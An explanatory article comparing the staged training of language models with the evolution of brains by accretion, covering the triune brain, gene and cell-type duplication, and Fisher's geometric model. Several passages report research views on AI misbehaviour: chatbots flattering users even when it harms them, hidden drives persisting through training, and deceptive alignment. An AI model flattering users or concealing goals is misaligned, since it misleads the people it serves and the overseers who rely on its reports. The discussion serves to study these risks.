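# How Fine-Tuning a Neural Network Differs from the Evolution of Brains by Accretion

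## What is the layering analogy, and what is it used to argue?

The layering analogy compares the training of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to the evolution of brains. Developers train the model in stages, each of which modifies what the previous one produced. Evolution similarly added structures and drives to animals that already had some. Writers on AI use the analogy to predict what sort of goals a trained system will end up with, and above all whether it will have a mix of conflicting drives, as humans do. A drive here means a lasting tendency to act toward some kind of outcome, such as eating or avoiding pain, whether or not the system feels anything.

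### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The function depends on its weights, or parameters, adjustable numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. The weights start out random, and training changes them in trillions of tiny steps, according to Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025).

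The procedure behind those steps is gradient descent. For each batch of text, the training software calculates how a small change in every weight would raise or lower the model's error, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ is the whole set of weights, L is the error and η is the step size. Later stages keep this basic rule but change the data or what counts as error.

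Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and the goal, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes it, is to maximize

$$\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

the summed log-probability of each token given the tokens before it. The result is a base model, which continues documents well but has had no training as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers go on with next-token training, now on example answers that the model is to imitate. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs, or from a second network that predicts human preferences. When every weight may change in a later stage, the term is full-parameter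 fine-tuning.

The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence described a current pipeline in unusual detail in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The team pretrained its largest model, which has about 379 billion weights, on 15.1 trillion tokens. Another 1.9 trillion tokens of "mid-training" followed, with the same objective but more carefully chosen material on reasoning, coding and long documents. The team then trained five copies with RL, each for a different domain such as web search or scientific reasoning, and merged their weights into one model. SFT came last, on about 330 billion tokens, about 2% of the pretraining total. So the order of the stages is not fixed, and a lineage of models can split and rejoin, unlike a stack of layers.

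People who fine-tune models readily use the language of descent. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), the developers of a model for Indian languages list two early rounds of SFT as retained ancestors of the model they released. The weights are what each stage inherits. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) formally defines training as a sequence of phases, each with its own data and objective, in which each phase starts from the weights left by earlier phases. Pretraining and the later stages share "almost nothing beyond the weights", according to *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026). Under full-parameter fine-tuning, all stages edit the same weights, and none has a separate set of its own.

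"Layer" also has an unrelated technical meaning, which is one of the successive steps of a network's computation. The largest K2-Horizon model has 61 layers, all present from the start of pretraining, and fine-tuning normally adds none.

### The analogy in four steps

Accretion means building by adding to or repurposing what exists, with the old parts kept in use. With that term, the argument runs as follows:

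1. Evolution built brains by accretion.
2. Accretion left humans with conflicting drives.
3. Staged training is also accretion, since each stage starts from the weights that the last one left.
4. Therefore a trained AI will have conflicting drives.

The classic source for the biological half of the analogy is *Evolution and Tinkering*, a lecture by the French biologist François Jacob (1977). He argued that natural selection works like a tinkerer who uses whatever is at hand, not like an engineer with a plan and purpose-made parts. In one of his examples, lungs began as pouches of the esophagus in fish that swallowed air in stagnant pools. He thought the human brain was an especially rough piece of tinkering, because evolution had added a neocortex, which handles reasoning, to an older system that handles emotion, and had never fully coordinated the two. He took this picture from Paul MacLean,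 the neuroscientist behind the three-part model of the brain. Jacob compared the result to a jet engine on an old horse cart and expected it to cause conflicts. The psychologist Gary Marcus made a similar case in a 2008 book. As *Gary Marcus’s Kluge and the benchmark of perfection* summarizes it, he argued that the mind is a "kluge", a clumsy but effective solution, because each evolutionary tweak built on the last.

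For example, a person can want to eat well and still crave ice cream. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain the craving in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Human ancestors had to eat long before they could understand nutrition, and it was easier for genes to link the taste of sugar to an existing reward system than to build in a concept of health. The craving remained after people learned about nutrition.

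Yudkowsky and Soares apply this point to AI. They argue that gradient descent tends to pick up whatever mechanism is easiest to reach and immediately useful. They think it fairly likely that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would pass through a phase with many shallow drives and inherit a mess of badly aimed goals from it. They give flattery as a present-day example. Companies reinforced answers that users liked, and chatbots seem to have acquired something like an impulse to flatter, which persists even when flattery harms the user.

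This account supports the fourth step of the argument, but it depends on layering less than it first appears to. Its key claim is that simple drives form before complex understanding does, which could happen within pretraining alone, with no boundary between stages. The two authors also attribute the contradictory urges of humans to many evolutionary pressures acting at the same time, and simultaneous pressures can produce conflict without any accretion. An antelope at a waterhole with a crocodile in it is both thirsty and afraid, whichever drive evolved first. The analogy works only if accretion is a cause of the conflict between human urges and didn't just happen alongside it.

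The claim that staged training is accretion has more direct support. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest that deep learning probably favors reusing mechanisms a network already has, much as evolution adapted the bones of the vertebrate forelimb for many purposes without growing a second set. Yet their conclusion is nearly the opposite of the four-step argument's. They reason that a base model has already learned to simulate many kinds of characters, so later training will most likely adapt that machinery into one assistant character rather than build a separate source of goals beside it. A cartoon popular among AI researchers shows the alternative, with the language model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, and the assistant as the friendly mask it wears. Accretion by repurposing and accretion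 by adding therefore lead to different expectations about conflict, and the four-step argument does not distinguish them.

Researchers also disagree about how worrying a conflicted AI would be. The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein considers the question in terms of coherence, the degree to which an agent's behavior serves one consistent set of goals. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) described humans as "a hot mess" of inconsistent and self-undermining behavior and, based on a small survey of expert judgments, suggested that smarter machines would be similar. He found this mildly reassuring because an incoherent AI would cause harm the way industrial accidents do, rather than by pursuing a single wrong goal to the end. Yudkowsky and Soares think a mess of strange goals in a sufficiently capable system leads to human extinction. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reader's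 reply to Sohl-Dickstein, argued that incoherence in animals is weak evidence about AI because developers make AI so differently from the way animals came about.

The layering argument also depends on which part of AI development is compared to evolution. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, compares gradient descent to evolution and human learning to what a model picks up from the text it is given during use, which suits the argument. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes instead compares the genome to the code that programmers write, and training to learning within a lifetime. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) similarly compares AI companies to evolution. On either of these last two views, fine-tuning is more like schooling or a change of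 career than the growth of a new brain region, and the history of brains would be the wrong basis for predictions about it.

### The case for a more unified AI

The opposing argument is that gradient descent calculates a correction for every weight at once, so a later stage of training can change any part of the network and does not have to work around what earlier stages built. If an old tendency lowers the score in a new stage, the correction acts on the weights that produce it. In another part of the supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note that gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly, while natural selection adjusts a compact genome that shapes the brain only indirectly. They conclude that training will find different solutions from evolution's, but do not suggest that these will be tidier. A reader could equally conclude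 that a process able to optimize all the weights together will produce something more unified than an animal.

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose defended a version of this view in a 2023 essay, arguing that gradient descent would tend to dismantle a hidden drive that did nothing useful and reuse its circuitry. Byrnes answered in *Thoughts on AI is easy to control by Pope and Belrose* that a person can have a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it, so the argument cannot hold for brains. Someone replied by asking how anyone knows that the brain isn't overwriting such desires. If Byrnes is right about people, and Pope and Belrose are right about gradient descent, then trained networks differ from animals in the way the opposing argument requires.

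The layering argument holds only if path dependence is fairly high. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger contrasted high path dependence, where what a network learns first affects what it can become, with low path dependence, where similar training processes converge on essentially the same simple solution whatever happened early on. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* describes the low case as one where speeding up the learning of one feature relative to another does not change the final outcome.

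Hubinger had evidence for both high and low path dependence. Researchers who fine-tuned the language model BERT several times on the same data got versions that sometimes behaved quite differently on new tasks. But networks learning arithmetic can make little progress for a long time and then learn the exact algorithm, as if the earlier period had made no difference. He leaned slightly toward low path dependence but considered both plausible. Neither result shows whether a drive from one training stage survives the next.

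The opposing argument also has a gap, because staged training doesn't optimize all the objectives together, even though gradient descent adjusts every weight at each stage. During RL, the update rule doesn't account for what pretraining taught unless developers build that in. An old tendency that never affects the score isn't directly corrected, though changes made for other reasons may damage it. When later training destroys earlier abilities this way, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. Experiments are needed to show whether old tendencies more often survive or are damaged.

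### Three meanings of "layered"

People who call a brain or a network layered may be making any of three claims:

- The old parts are physically unchanged. In a network, this means that the weights have the same values after a later stage as before it.
- The old parts still function. Whatever has happened to the weights, the earlier abilities and tendencies remain and still influence behavior.
- The old parts conflict with the new ones. They push behavior in different directions, and neither reliably wins.

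One of these claims can be true when another is false. Training could shift every weight slightly and leave an old ability intact. A structure can also stay in place without being useful. In the Quanta Magazine interview, Saphra describes image-recognition networks with neurons that respond strongly to a single class of picture, such as cats. These neurons look essential, but networks perform better when researchers prevent them from forming. Old parts can also function for a very long time without conflict. Jacob himself thought the wing, which evolved from a leg, was far better integrated than the brain, though evolution made both from old material.

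Each claim also needs different evidence. Comparing weights before and after fine-tuning can help test the claim of physical change. To find out whether old parts still function, researchers have to test for old abilities or trace the circuits behind them. Conflict is harder to establish, because a system can behave inconsistently for reasons unrelated to its history, including lack of skill.

The main proposed difference between the two processes is that fine-tuning can rewrite any weight, while evolution mostly adds and repurposes. This is best treated as a hypothesis, but there is a good biological reason for it. One gene often affects many traits (pleiotropy), so changing it for the sake of one trait disturbs others. Jacob described a way around such constraints. An accidental second copy of a gene is free to change while the original keeps its function (duplication and divergence), which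 favors addition over rewriting. But Jacob also thought that mammals came to differ mainly through regulatory mutations, which alter when and where the body uses the same components, and small changes of that sort can reshape the whole animal.

The hypothesis's claim about fine-tuning also needs care. A method that can change every weight may change them a lot or a little in practice. Developers can also freeze the old weights, so that training can't change them, and train only an adapter, a small set of new weights added to the network. The most common type, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin matrices to a large frozen one. Training an adapter adds something new and leaves the old unchanged, as evolution does according to the hypothesis.

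## Did evolution build the brain in layers?

Paul MacLean, the neuroscientist behind Jacob's picture of the human brain, proposed the best-known version of the claim that evolution put new brain parts on top of unchanged old ones. Biologists who study brain evolution reject his model, but they agree that much of the brain is very old. They have also found that new genes, cell types and brain regions often begin as copies of existing ones, which is a form of accretion. The first step of the layering argument is therefore partly true, but MacLean's model is a poor guide to which part is true.

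### The triune brain and its critics

In the 1960s MacLean proposed that humans have a "triune" (three-in-one) brain, whose parts date from different stages of evolution. He called the parts complexes, and Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* describes them as follows:

- The reptilian complex consists of the brainstem and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the forebrain that help animals form habits. MacLean thought it produced aggression, dominance, territorial behavior and ritual displays.
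- The paleomammalian ("old mammal") complex includes the amygdala, the hypothalamus and the cingulate cortex, which play large roles in emotion. He thought these structures arose in the earliest mammals, which had to bond with family members and raise young.
- The neomammalian ("new mammal") complex is the neocortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, which he connected with planning, language and self-awareness.

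MacLean also thought the three complexes remained semi-independent brains, each with its own intelligence, memory and subjective experience. On this view, someone who craves ice cream while trying to eat well is experiencing a conflict between these brains. The anatomy was reasonable for its time, since biologists then believed that the forebrains of reptiles and birds were mostly basal ganglia. If that had been true, a lizard's brain would have looked something like a human brain without the outer parts. The astronomer Carl Sagan later popularized the model, and McGill University holds him partly responsible for the widespread belief that humans have a lizard brain.

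MacLean's dates were wrong. The basal ganglia are far older than reptiles, and the earliest jawed fish already had them. *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement* (Cisek, 2019) reports that lampreys, jawless fish whose ancestors split from ours about 520 million years ago, also have basal ganglia, which match those of other vertebrates in every detail that researchers have examined. The earliest mammals also had a well-formed neocortex, so mammals never had the "old" complex without the "new" one. Behavior doesn't fit the scheme either, because many reptiles look after their young and some birds make tools.

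In *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020) argued against the model to psychologists, who they said were still teaching it long after neurobiologists had dropped it. They examined 20 introductory psychology textbooks published between 2009 and 2017. Fourteen mentioned brain evolution, and 12 of those (86%) contained at least one layering error, according to results quoted in Freethought Blogs' *Psychologists don't really believe that, do they?* (2020). The most widely used introductory textbook compared the brain to a landscape where new ground covers the old and digging down uncovers fossils.

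The three authors deny both that vertebrate brains evolved by adding newer structures over older ones and that such additions gave animals more complex psychological abilities. They say all vertebrates have the same basic brain regions, a forebrain, a midbrain and a hindbrain, which have changed in form along every branch of the family tree. A lizard alive today isn't a human ancestor, and its brain has been evolving for as long as a human's since the two lineages split.

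These critics don't deny that the human brain contains very old parts. By their account, more of the brain is old, since the forebrain, like the rest of it, dates back to early vertebrates. They reject the idea that the old parts stayed the same while evolution worked on new ones. People do have competing urges, but the triune brain no longer explains them. Ben Thomas, who wrote the Scientific American piece, accepts that some neural networks inhibit others, but points out that these networks don't follow the boundaries between MacLean's complexes.

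### How one control system becomes several

Cisek instead treats each new brain function as an extension of an earlier mechanism. He recommends building a theory of behavior in the order in which evolution made the changes, a method he calls phylogenetic refinement. Scientists who want to distinguish cognition from the control of movement, for example, should be able to say when and how the two separated within a single ancestral system.

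He thinks of that ancestral system as a set of feedback loops. In each loop, a condition such as hunger or a nearby threat motivates an action that tends to remove it. A hungry animal, for example, looks for food, eats and stops looking. New functions arise when one of these loops differentiates into two or more.

One of Cisek's examples is escape and approach. The common ancestor of chordates, the group that includes vertebrates, probably resembled amphioxus, a small, somewhat worm-like sea animal that still exists. This ancestor had a single patch of light-sensitive cells at the front of its body. When a shadow fell on the patch, a group of neurons made the animal swim away. Those neurons were the forerunner of the tectum, a visual center in the midbrain.

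In a later ancestor the patch split in two, and the halves moved to the sides of the head. Each half sent signals to the opposite side of the tectum, and each side of the tectum sent its output down its own side of the body, so a shadow on the left made the animal turn right before it fled. The patches then became eyes with lenses, and the tectum developed a map of the surrounding space, which allowed the animal to aim its escape. Finally, the front part of the tectum, which receives signals about the space straight ahead, developed output connections that crossed to the other side of the body. These connections turned the animal toward an object instead of away from it, so approach evolved as a modification of escape.

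Living animals provide evidence for this sequence. Electrically stimulating most sites in the lamprey tectum produces escape movements, while stimulating a region at the front makes the animal turn toward things and swim. In rodents, stimulating the middle of the corresponding structure produces defensive behavior, and stimulating its sides produces approach. Cisek (2022), in *Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates*, reports the same two circuits in jawed fish, amphibians and birds. He calls his overall sequence hypothetical, and no one can observe the intermediate animals. Still, amphioxus seems to have only the escape circuit and lampreys have both, as one would expect if escape came first.

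This step gave animals two drives that can conflict, approach and escape. The lamprey tectum also contains a way to choose between them. Small objects activate the approach cells, which respond easily. Large, looming objects activate the escape cells, which need a stronger signal and then shut approach down. When there are several prey, the approach cells suppress one another until only one target remains, which keeps the animal from heading for their average position and missing them all. The newer function and the means of reconciling it with the older one are in the same piece of tissue. A drive can therefore grow out of an older one without the poor coordination between old and new parts that Jacob blamed for human conflicts.

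### Copying genes, cell clusters and pathways

Duplication and divergence is closer to the ordinary idea of accretion, because it adds parts to an animal. Researchers have looked for it in genes, clusters of neurons and whole pathways, and the evidence is weakest for pathways.

The entire genome was duplicated in an early ancestor of all vertebrates, and further duplications followed separately in the jawed and jawless lineages. In *Whole-genome duplication shaped cell-type evolution in the vertebrate brain* (*Nature*, June 2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues investigated whether the spare genes helped produce the vertebrate brain's many cell types. They compared gene activity in individual brain cells from humans, mice, lizards, lampreys and amphioxus. The amphioxus lineage split off before the duplications, so it gives an idea of what came earlier. The team grouped the cells by their active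 genes and identified markers, which are genes more active in one kind of cell than in others.

Most of the main families of vertebrate brain cells had no one-to-one counterpart in amphioxus. Genes left over from the whole-genome duplications were markers more often than chance would predict, while genes from smaller duplications were markers less often.

That correlation doesn't show which came first. New cell types might have evolved first and only later come to use different copies of the duplicated genes. To find out, Zhu and colleagues examined glia, the brain's non-neuronal support cells. In vertebrates, different copies of the same ancestral genes distinguish astrocytes from oligodendrocytes, the cells that insulate nerve fibers. In amphioxus, the single versions of these genes are active together in the same glial cells. This suggests that one ancestral cell type used all of these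 genes, and that the duplicates later helped it split into specialized types. The team doesn't regard this as proof that the duplications were necessary. Other lineages have duplicated their genomes without a comparable burst of new cell types.

The fate of the copies matters most for the layering argument. Most duplicated genes disappear. Among those that survived, about 78% of the changes in marker use were copies dividing up an ancestral role, and about 21% were a copy gaining a new role. The team acknowledges that its method may detect division more easily than novelty. Even so, the result complicates Jacob's description, in which the original gene keeps its role, because when two copies divide the old role, neither can be identified as the old part.

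The cerebellar nuclei show copying on a larger scale. These clusters of neurons carry the output of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain involved in movement and cognition. Lampreys and other jawless fish have no cerebellar nuclei, amphibians have one pair, reptiles and birds have two, and mammals have three. The extra pairs could have come from copying a whole region, splitting a region that did several jobs, or assembling existing cell types into something new.

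Kebschull, Richman and colleagues (2020), in *Cerebellar nuclei evolved by repeatedly duplicating a conserved cell-type set*, tested these possibilities by measuring gene activity in single cells from mice, chickens and humans. They also mapped where each cell type sits in the mouse and chicken brains. In both animals, every subdivision of the nuclei contained the same three classes of inhibitory neuron, which quiet other cells, and the same two classes of excitatory neuron, which activate them. In mice, the inhibitory neurons were much the same in all three nuclei, but the excitatory neurons formed 15 types, each found in only one nucleus. The nuclei sent fibers to similar parts of the brain, but often to slightly shifted targets. The team concluded that evolution had repeatedly duplicated the entire set of cell types, and that the excitatory neurons had then diverged.

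This is good evidence that evolution can add a brain part beside an older one of the same kind. But the parts kept changing afterward. The human lateral nucleus, which biologists consider the youngest of the three, is 17 times larger than either of the others, and one class of excitatory neuron has expanded there relative to the other. The original nucleus is also known only by inference from mammals and birds. Kutscher, Aprile and colleagues (2025), in *Conference Report*, describe work in Kebschull's laboratory on amphibians and lungfish, which should give a better idea of what it contained.

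Copying at one scale can also supply material for copying at another. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 20 established marker genes for the excitatory neurons in these nuclei came from the ancient genome duplications, which happened at least 150 million years before these cell types appeared.

*Brain evolution by brain pathway duplication* (Chakraborty and Jarvis, 2015) extends the idea, as a hypothesis, to whole pathways. Its main example is vocal learning, the ability to imitate and modify sounds. Humans and a few other groups of mammals have this ability, as do parrots, songbirds and hummingbirds, and the birds and humans evolved it independently. In these birds and in humans, the forebrain circuits for learned sounds lie within or next to circuits that control other movements. Chakraborty and Jarvis suggest that a developing brain normally makes several parallel copies of a pathway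 for learning movements, each connected to different muscles. A vocal learner's brain would make one more copy, connected to the neurons that control breathing and the voice.

A comparison of thousands of genes supports part of this account. Gene activity in the song and speech regions resembles that of neighboring movement regions more closely than that of hearing regions. Parrots also have a second song system wrapped around the first, which may have come from a further, partial duplication. But a song region that developed from part of an existing movement area would resemble its neighbors too, so the similarity doesn't show that anything was copied. Other researchers have proposed that the vocal pathways came from hearing circuits, came from a cognitive region, or arose without any precursor. Chakraborty and Jarvis note that duplication could still have occurred under the first two proposals,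 which makes their hypothesis compatible with a lot of evidence but also hard to refute.

### Old parts in new roles

Evolution can also find a new use for a part without copying it. This was the core of Jacob's idea of tinkering, and according to Arizona State University's *Francois Jacob (1920-2013)*, he thought it was most apparent at the molecular level. In 1982 the paleontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba coined the term exaptation for a useful feature that natural selection did not originally shape for its present use. Feathers are a standard example, since they probably kept animals warm before they helped any fly. They also applied the term to features that had no function when they first appeared, and recognized that selection can modify a feature once it has a new role.

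Dopamine, a chemical that neurons use to communicate, may be an example in the brain. Cisek follows an earlier proposal that it first switched animals between feeding where they were and searching elsewhere. Vertebrates later began using it for other purposes, such as signaling rewards. It still affects how worms, mollusks and vertebrates search for food, so the old role appears to have survived alongside the newer ones.

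Repurposing doesn't always preserve the earlier use. In *Cellular development and evolution of the mammalian cerebellum*, Sepp, Leiss and colleagues (2023) measured gene activity in almost 400,000 cells from the cerebellums of humans, mice and opossums, from early development to adulthood. The overall programs of gene activity that define each cell type have lasted for at least 160 million years, but many individual genes have started or stopped being active in a cell type in one of the species.

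### Loss and reorganization

Evolution also removes brain parts, which is difficult for any account based on stacking to explain. *Developmental origins of diversity in cerebellar output nuclei* reports that teleosts, the group that includes most living fish, have no cerebellar nuclei and use a different kind of cell for the equivalent job. Kebschull and colleagues infer that the last common ancestor of all jawed vertebrates had one pair of these nuclei. If both claims are right, the nuclei either disappeared or changed beyond recognition in the ancestors of teleosts. Hagfish, jawless relatives of lampreys, have partly lost one of the hindbrain structures that resemble the cerebellum, according to *Morphological development of the dorsal hindbrain in an elasmobranch fish (Leucoraja erinacea)*.

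The most striking reorganization is in the pallium, the outer part of the forebrain. In mammals most of it is neocortex, where neurons form six layers. These are layers of cells within one structure, unrelated to MacLean's three. Cells in the deeper layers send signals out of the cortex, cells in the upper layers send them to other parts of the cortex, and this arrangement repeats across the whole sheet (Lancaster, 2024, *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*). In birds, the pallium is instead made of clusters of interconnected neurons. In ray-finned fish, a group that includes the teleosts, the pallium folds outward as it develops.

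Mammals and birds inherited a pallium from a common ancestor, and each lineage organized it differently. Mammals therefore didn't acquire a neocortex by adding it on top of a bird-like or lizard-like brain. The clustered arrangement in birds isn't a sign of an unfinished brain, since some crows and parrots have more densely packed forebrain neurons than primates do and show advanced abilities such as tool use.

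*Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* (He, Streelman and Qiu, 2026) compared 300,905 forebrain cells from eleven species, from lampreys to humans, to examine what stayed the same despite these anatomical differences. Cells of the same major type generally had similar patterns of gene activity even in distantly related animals, and evolution had mostly modified existing types instead of producing new ones. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that most of the major families were already present in the ancestor of all living vertebrates.

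Similar cells don't necessarily occupy similar places, though. Some cells in the bird pallium resemble cells near the mammalian hippocampus more than cells in most of the neocortex. Biologists still disagree about which regions of the two brains correspond. If evolution had simply added layers, they could match the old regions and identify the new ones much more easily.

### How far "mostly adds and repurposes" is right

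The phrase is a largely accurate description of where new brain parts come from. The approach circuit came from a control system for escape, and the additional cerebellar nuclei probably came from copies of an earlier nucleus. Evolution has to work with variations on animals that already function. Pleiotropy and the early steps of development limit which variations can spread.

Evolution often changes the size and proportions of existing parts, which the phrase leaves out. Humans have roughly twice as many cortical neurons as other great apes, yet Lancaster reports no difference in the cortex's layers. Researchers haven't established that humans have any type of neuron that all other primates lack. The human lineage mainly expanded existing parts, even though popular accounts would most expect a new layer there.

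The phrase is also misleading if it implies that the old parts stay unchanged. Of the three meanings of "layered", biology supports physical preservation least. Continued function has much better support, including the ancient escape circuit and the infant reflexes that can return in adults after brain damage. Training an adapter beside frozen weights is more strictly additive than any of these changes to the brain. The cerebellar nuclei come closest, but they continued to evolve after the copying.

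## What can each process change, and what keeps the rest in place?

A mutation can change any part of a genome, just as a gradient can change any weight in a network. Mutations can also make a genome longer or shorter. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* (Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues, 2019) lists insertions, deletions and chromosome duplications alongside changes to single letters of DNA. Full-parameter fine-tuning normally leaves the number and arrangement of the weights unchanged. The two processes also differ in which changes they try and which of those changes last.

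### Mutation and the gradient

Mutations happen whether or not they would help. Each one enters an animal along with all of that animal's other genes, and selection depends only on whether the animal as a whole reproduces. Miller, Hale and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Principles for Next-Generation Neuroscience*, emphasize that selection acts directly on function, including behavior, and only indirectly on the anatomy of the nervous system. In sea slugs, for example, what looks like a single behavior evolved several times with different circuits, since any wiring that produced the behavior was good enough.

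Chance also plays a large part. Nichol and colleagues note that a helpful mutation can disappear through bad luck, and that a harmful one can spread through a small population. In a simple model of a population of N individuals, a mutation that doesn't affect fitness has a 1 in N chance of eventually spreading to all of them.

Gradient descent, by contrast, gives every weight its own direction to move in. For a model with 7 billion weights, each batch of text yields 7 billion estimates, one for the effect of moving each weight while the others stay fixed. In RL, the score often applies to a whole answer, much as fitness applies to a whole organism, but the training software still converts it into a direction for each weight. These estimates are noisier than in next-token training because hundreds of tokens may share the credit for one score.

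Gradient descent therefore has far more information to work with, but random variation and selection can follow the same gradient on average without calculating it. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) analyzed a very simple form of artificial evolution. All the weights of a single network receive small random changes, which are kept only if the network's error doesn't rise. As the changes become very small, the network's average path becomes that of gradient descent with a rescaled step size. If changes that raise the error are sometimes kept too, the average path is that of ordinary gradient descent.

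The noise around that average makes the method slow. Let σ be the typical size of the random change to each weight. By Whitelam and colleagues' equations, each round under the strict rule moves the network about 0.4σ toward lower error and also adds random movement, with a variance of σ²/2 in every weight. For a network with a million weights, the random movement comes to about 700σ per round, nearly 1,800 times the progress. The method still works because random movements partly cancel over many rounds while progress adds up. The proof also covers only a single network whose weights mutate directly, not animals, whose mutations affect the brain through a genome.

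### Fisher's geometric model

The geneticist Ronald Fisher devised a simple model of why random changes so rarely improve a complicated organism. It represents an organism as a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each trait. The organism's fitness depends only on its distance d from a single optimum, and a mutation moves it a distance r in a random direction.

Let θ be the angle between the mutation and the straight line to the optimum. After the mutation, the squared distance to the optimum is

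$$d^2 + r^2 - 2rd\cos\theta,$$

which is smaller than d² only if cos θ is greater than r/2d. In other words, the mutation must point toward the optimum accurately enough to make up for the distance it moves sideways. That is hard in a space with many dimensions, where almost every random direction is close to a right angle from any given line. There cos θ roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, so the probability that the mutation helps is about

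$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{r\sqrt{n}}{2d}\right),$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

*Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* describes the same result in terms of fitness. If fitness is minus half the squared distance, the effect of a random change of length r is roughly normal with a mean of −r²/2, so the average change is harmful. The spread around that average shrinks as dimensions are added, so a larger share of changes are harmful.

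Suppose that a mutation covers 1% of the distance to the optimum, so r/d = 0.01:

| Number of traits (n) | r√n / 2d | Chance that a random change helps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | about 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | about 0.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | about 3 in 10 million |

An exact gradient step of the same length goes straight toward the optimum and shortens the distance by 1%, whatever n is. Random changes are more likely to help if they are smaller. With a million traits, a mutation a tenth as long helps about 31% of the time, but it gains much less when it does.

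As Nichol and colleagues describe it, the model has one optimum, independent traits and no genes, and every mutation affects every trait. Biologists have relaxed some of these assumptions. *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogenetically across animals* uses a version in which each mutation affects only some of the traits. *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects* found that the model's predictions fit better when researchers measure complexity for each gene instead of for the whole organism. The n that matters for a real mutation may therefore be much smaller than the number of traits an animal has, in which case random changes would do better than in the bottom row of the table.

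In earlier theory, more complex organisms take smaller steps toward a fixed optimum, but *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* finds that they take larger steps when the optimum keeps shifting. *Fisher's Geometric Model as a Tool to Study Speciation* recommends using the model to make predictions about fitness, without assuming that it literally describes an animal's traits.

An experiment with bacteria supported one of those predictions, that organisms far from the optimum have more helpful mutations available. *Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection* followed populations whose founders had defects of differing severity in their machinery for making proteins. Populations from the three founders with the worst defects acquired 5, 10 and 12 mutations specific to that machinery, while populations from the other three acquired none. Part of a cell can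 therefore stay unchanged for a while because no easy improvements to it remain.

The exact gradient step in the comparison is an idealization as well. Real training estimates the gradient from one batch of examples, so a step that reduces the error on that batch may increase it on others. Even a perfect gradient estimate is exact only for an infinitely small step. Training changes all the weights at once, though it calculates each change as if the other weights were fixed, and the step can overshoot if the error surface curves sharply. Gradient descent still moves in the right direction much more often than chance would, but in real networks this doesn't guarantee an improvement as it does in Fisher's model.

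### Random changes in real networks

Random changes to a pretrained language model can help more often than Fisher's model would predict. If every weight counted as a trait in that model, changes of any noticeable size would almost never help. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to all the weights of pretrained models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and tested the altered models on tasks such as math problems. The share of changes that helped rose steadily with model size, and on some tasks most changes helped. Random search on a network with no pretraining got almost nowhere.

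The number of weights is evidently the wrong value for n. Gan and Isola suggest that only a few directions in the space of weights matter much for any one task, which would make a random change far less likely to do damage. They also found that some of the improvement was shallow. When they combined the answers of the 50 best altered versions of one model by vote on grade-school math problems, 19.0 percentage points of the gain came from putting answers in the expected format and 12.3 from getting more problems right.

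Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) have since questioned how much random changes to the weights contribute. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, they reproduced the gains, then matched or beat them on most reasoning tasks without altering any weights. They randomly biased a frozen model toward some tokens over others, kept the variants that did best on a small test, and took a vote among their answers. On one set of math problems, this raised accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for random changes to the weights. So the gains from voting don't show that the region around a pretrained model is full of more skilled models, though Dufour and colleagues don't rule it out. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tried 300 random weight changes at several sizes. For three of the behaviors it tested, no model showed an improvement that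 held up on new examples.

Fisher's pattern does appear after a model has trained on a task for some time. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model on small sudoku puzzles with an algorithm that tries 30 random changes in each round. At the start, random changes left the average score about the same, and many of them helped. By round 100, larger changes consistently lowered the score. For much of the later training, all 30 altered models did worse than the model they came from, although much smaller changes still helped sometimes. Fisher's formula implies this pattern, because the chance of improvement falls as the model gets closer to the optimum and rises as the change gets smaller.

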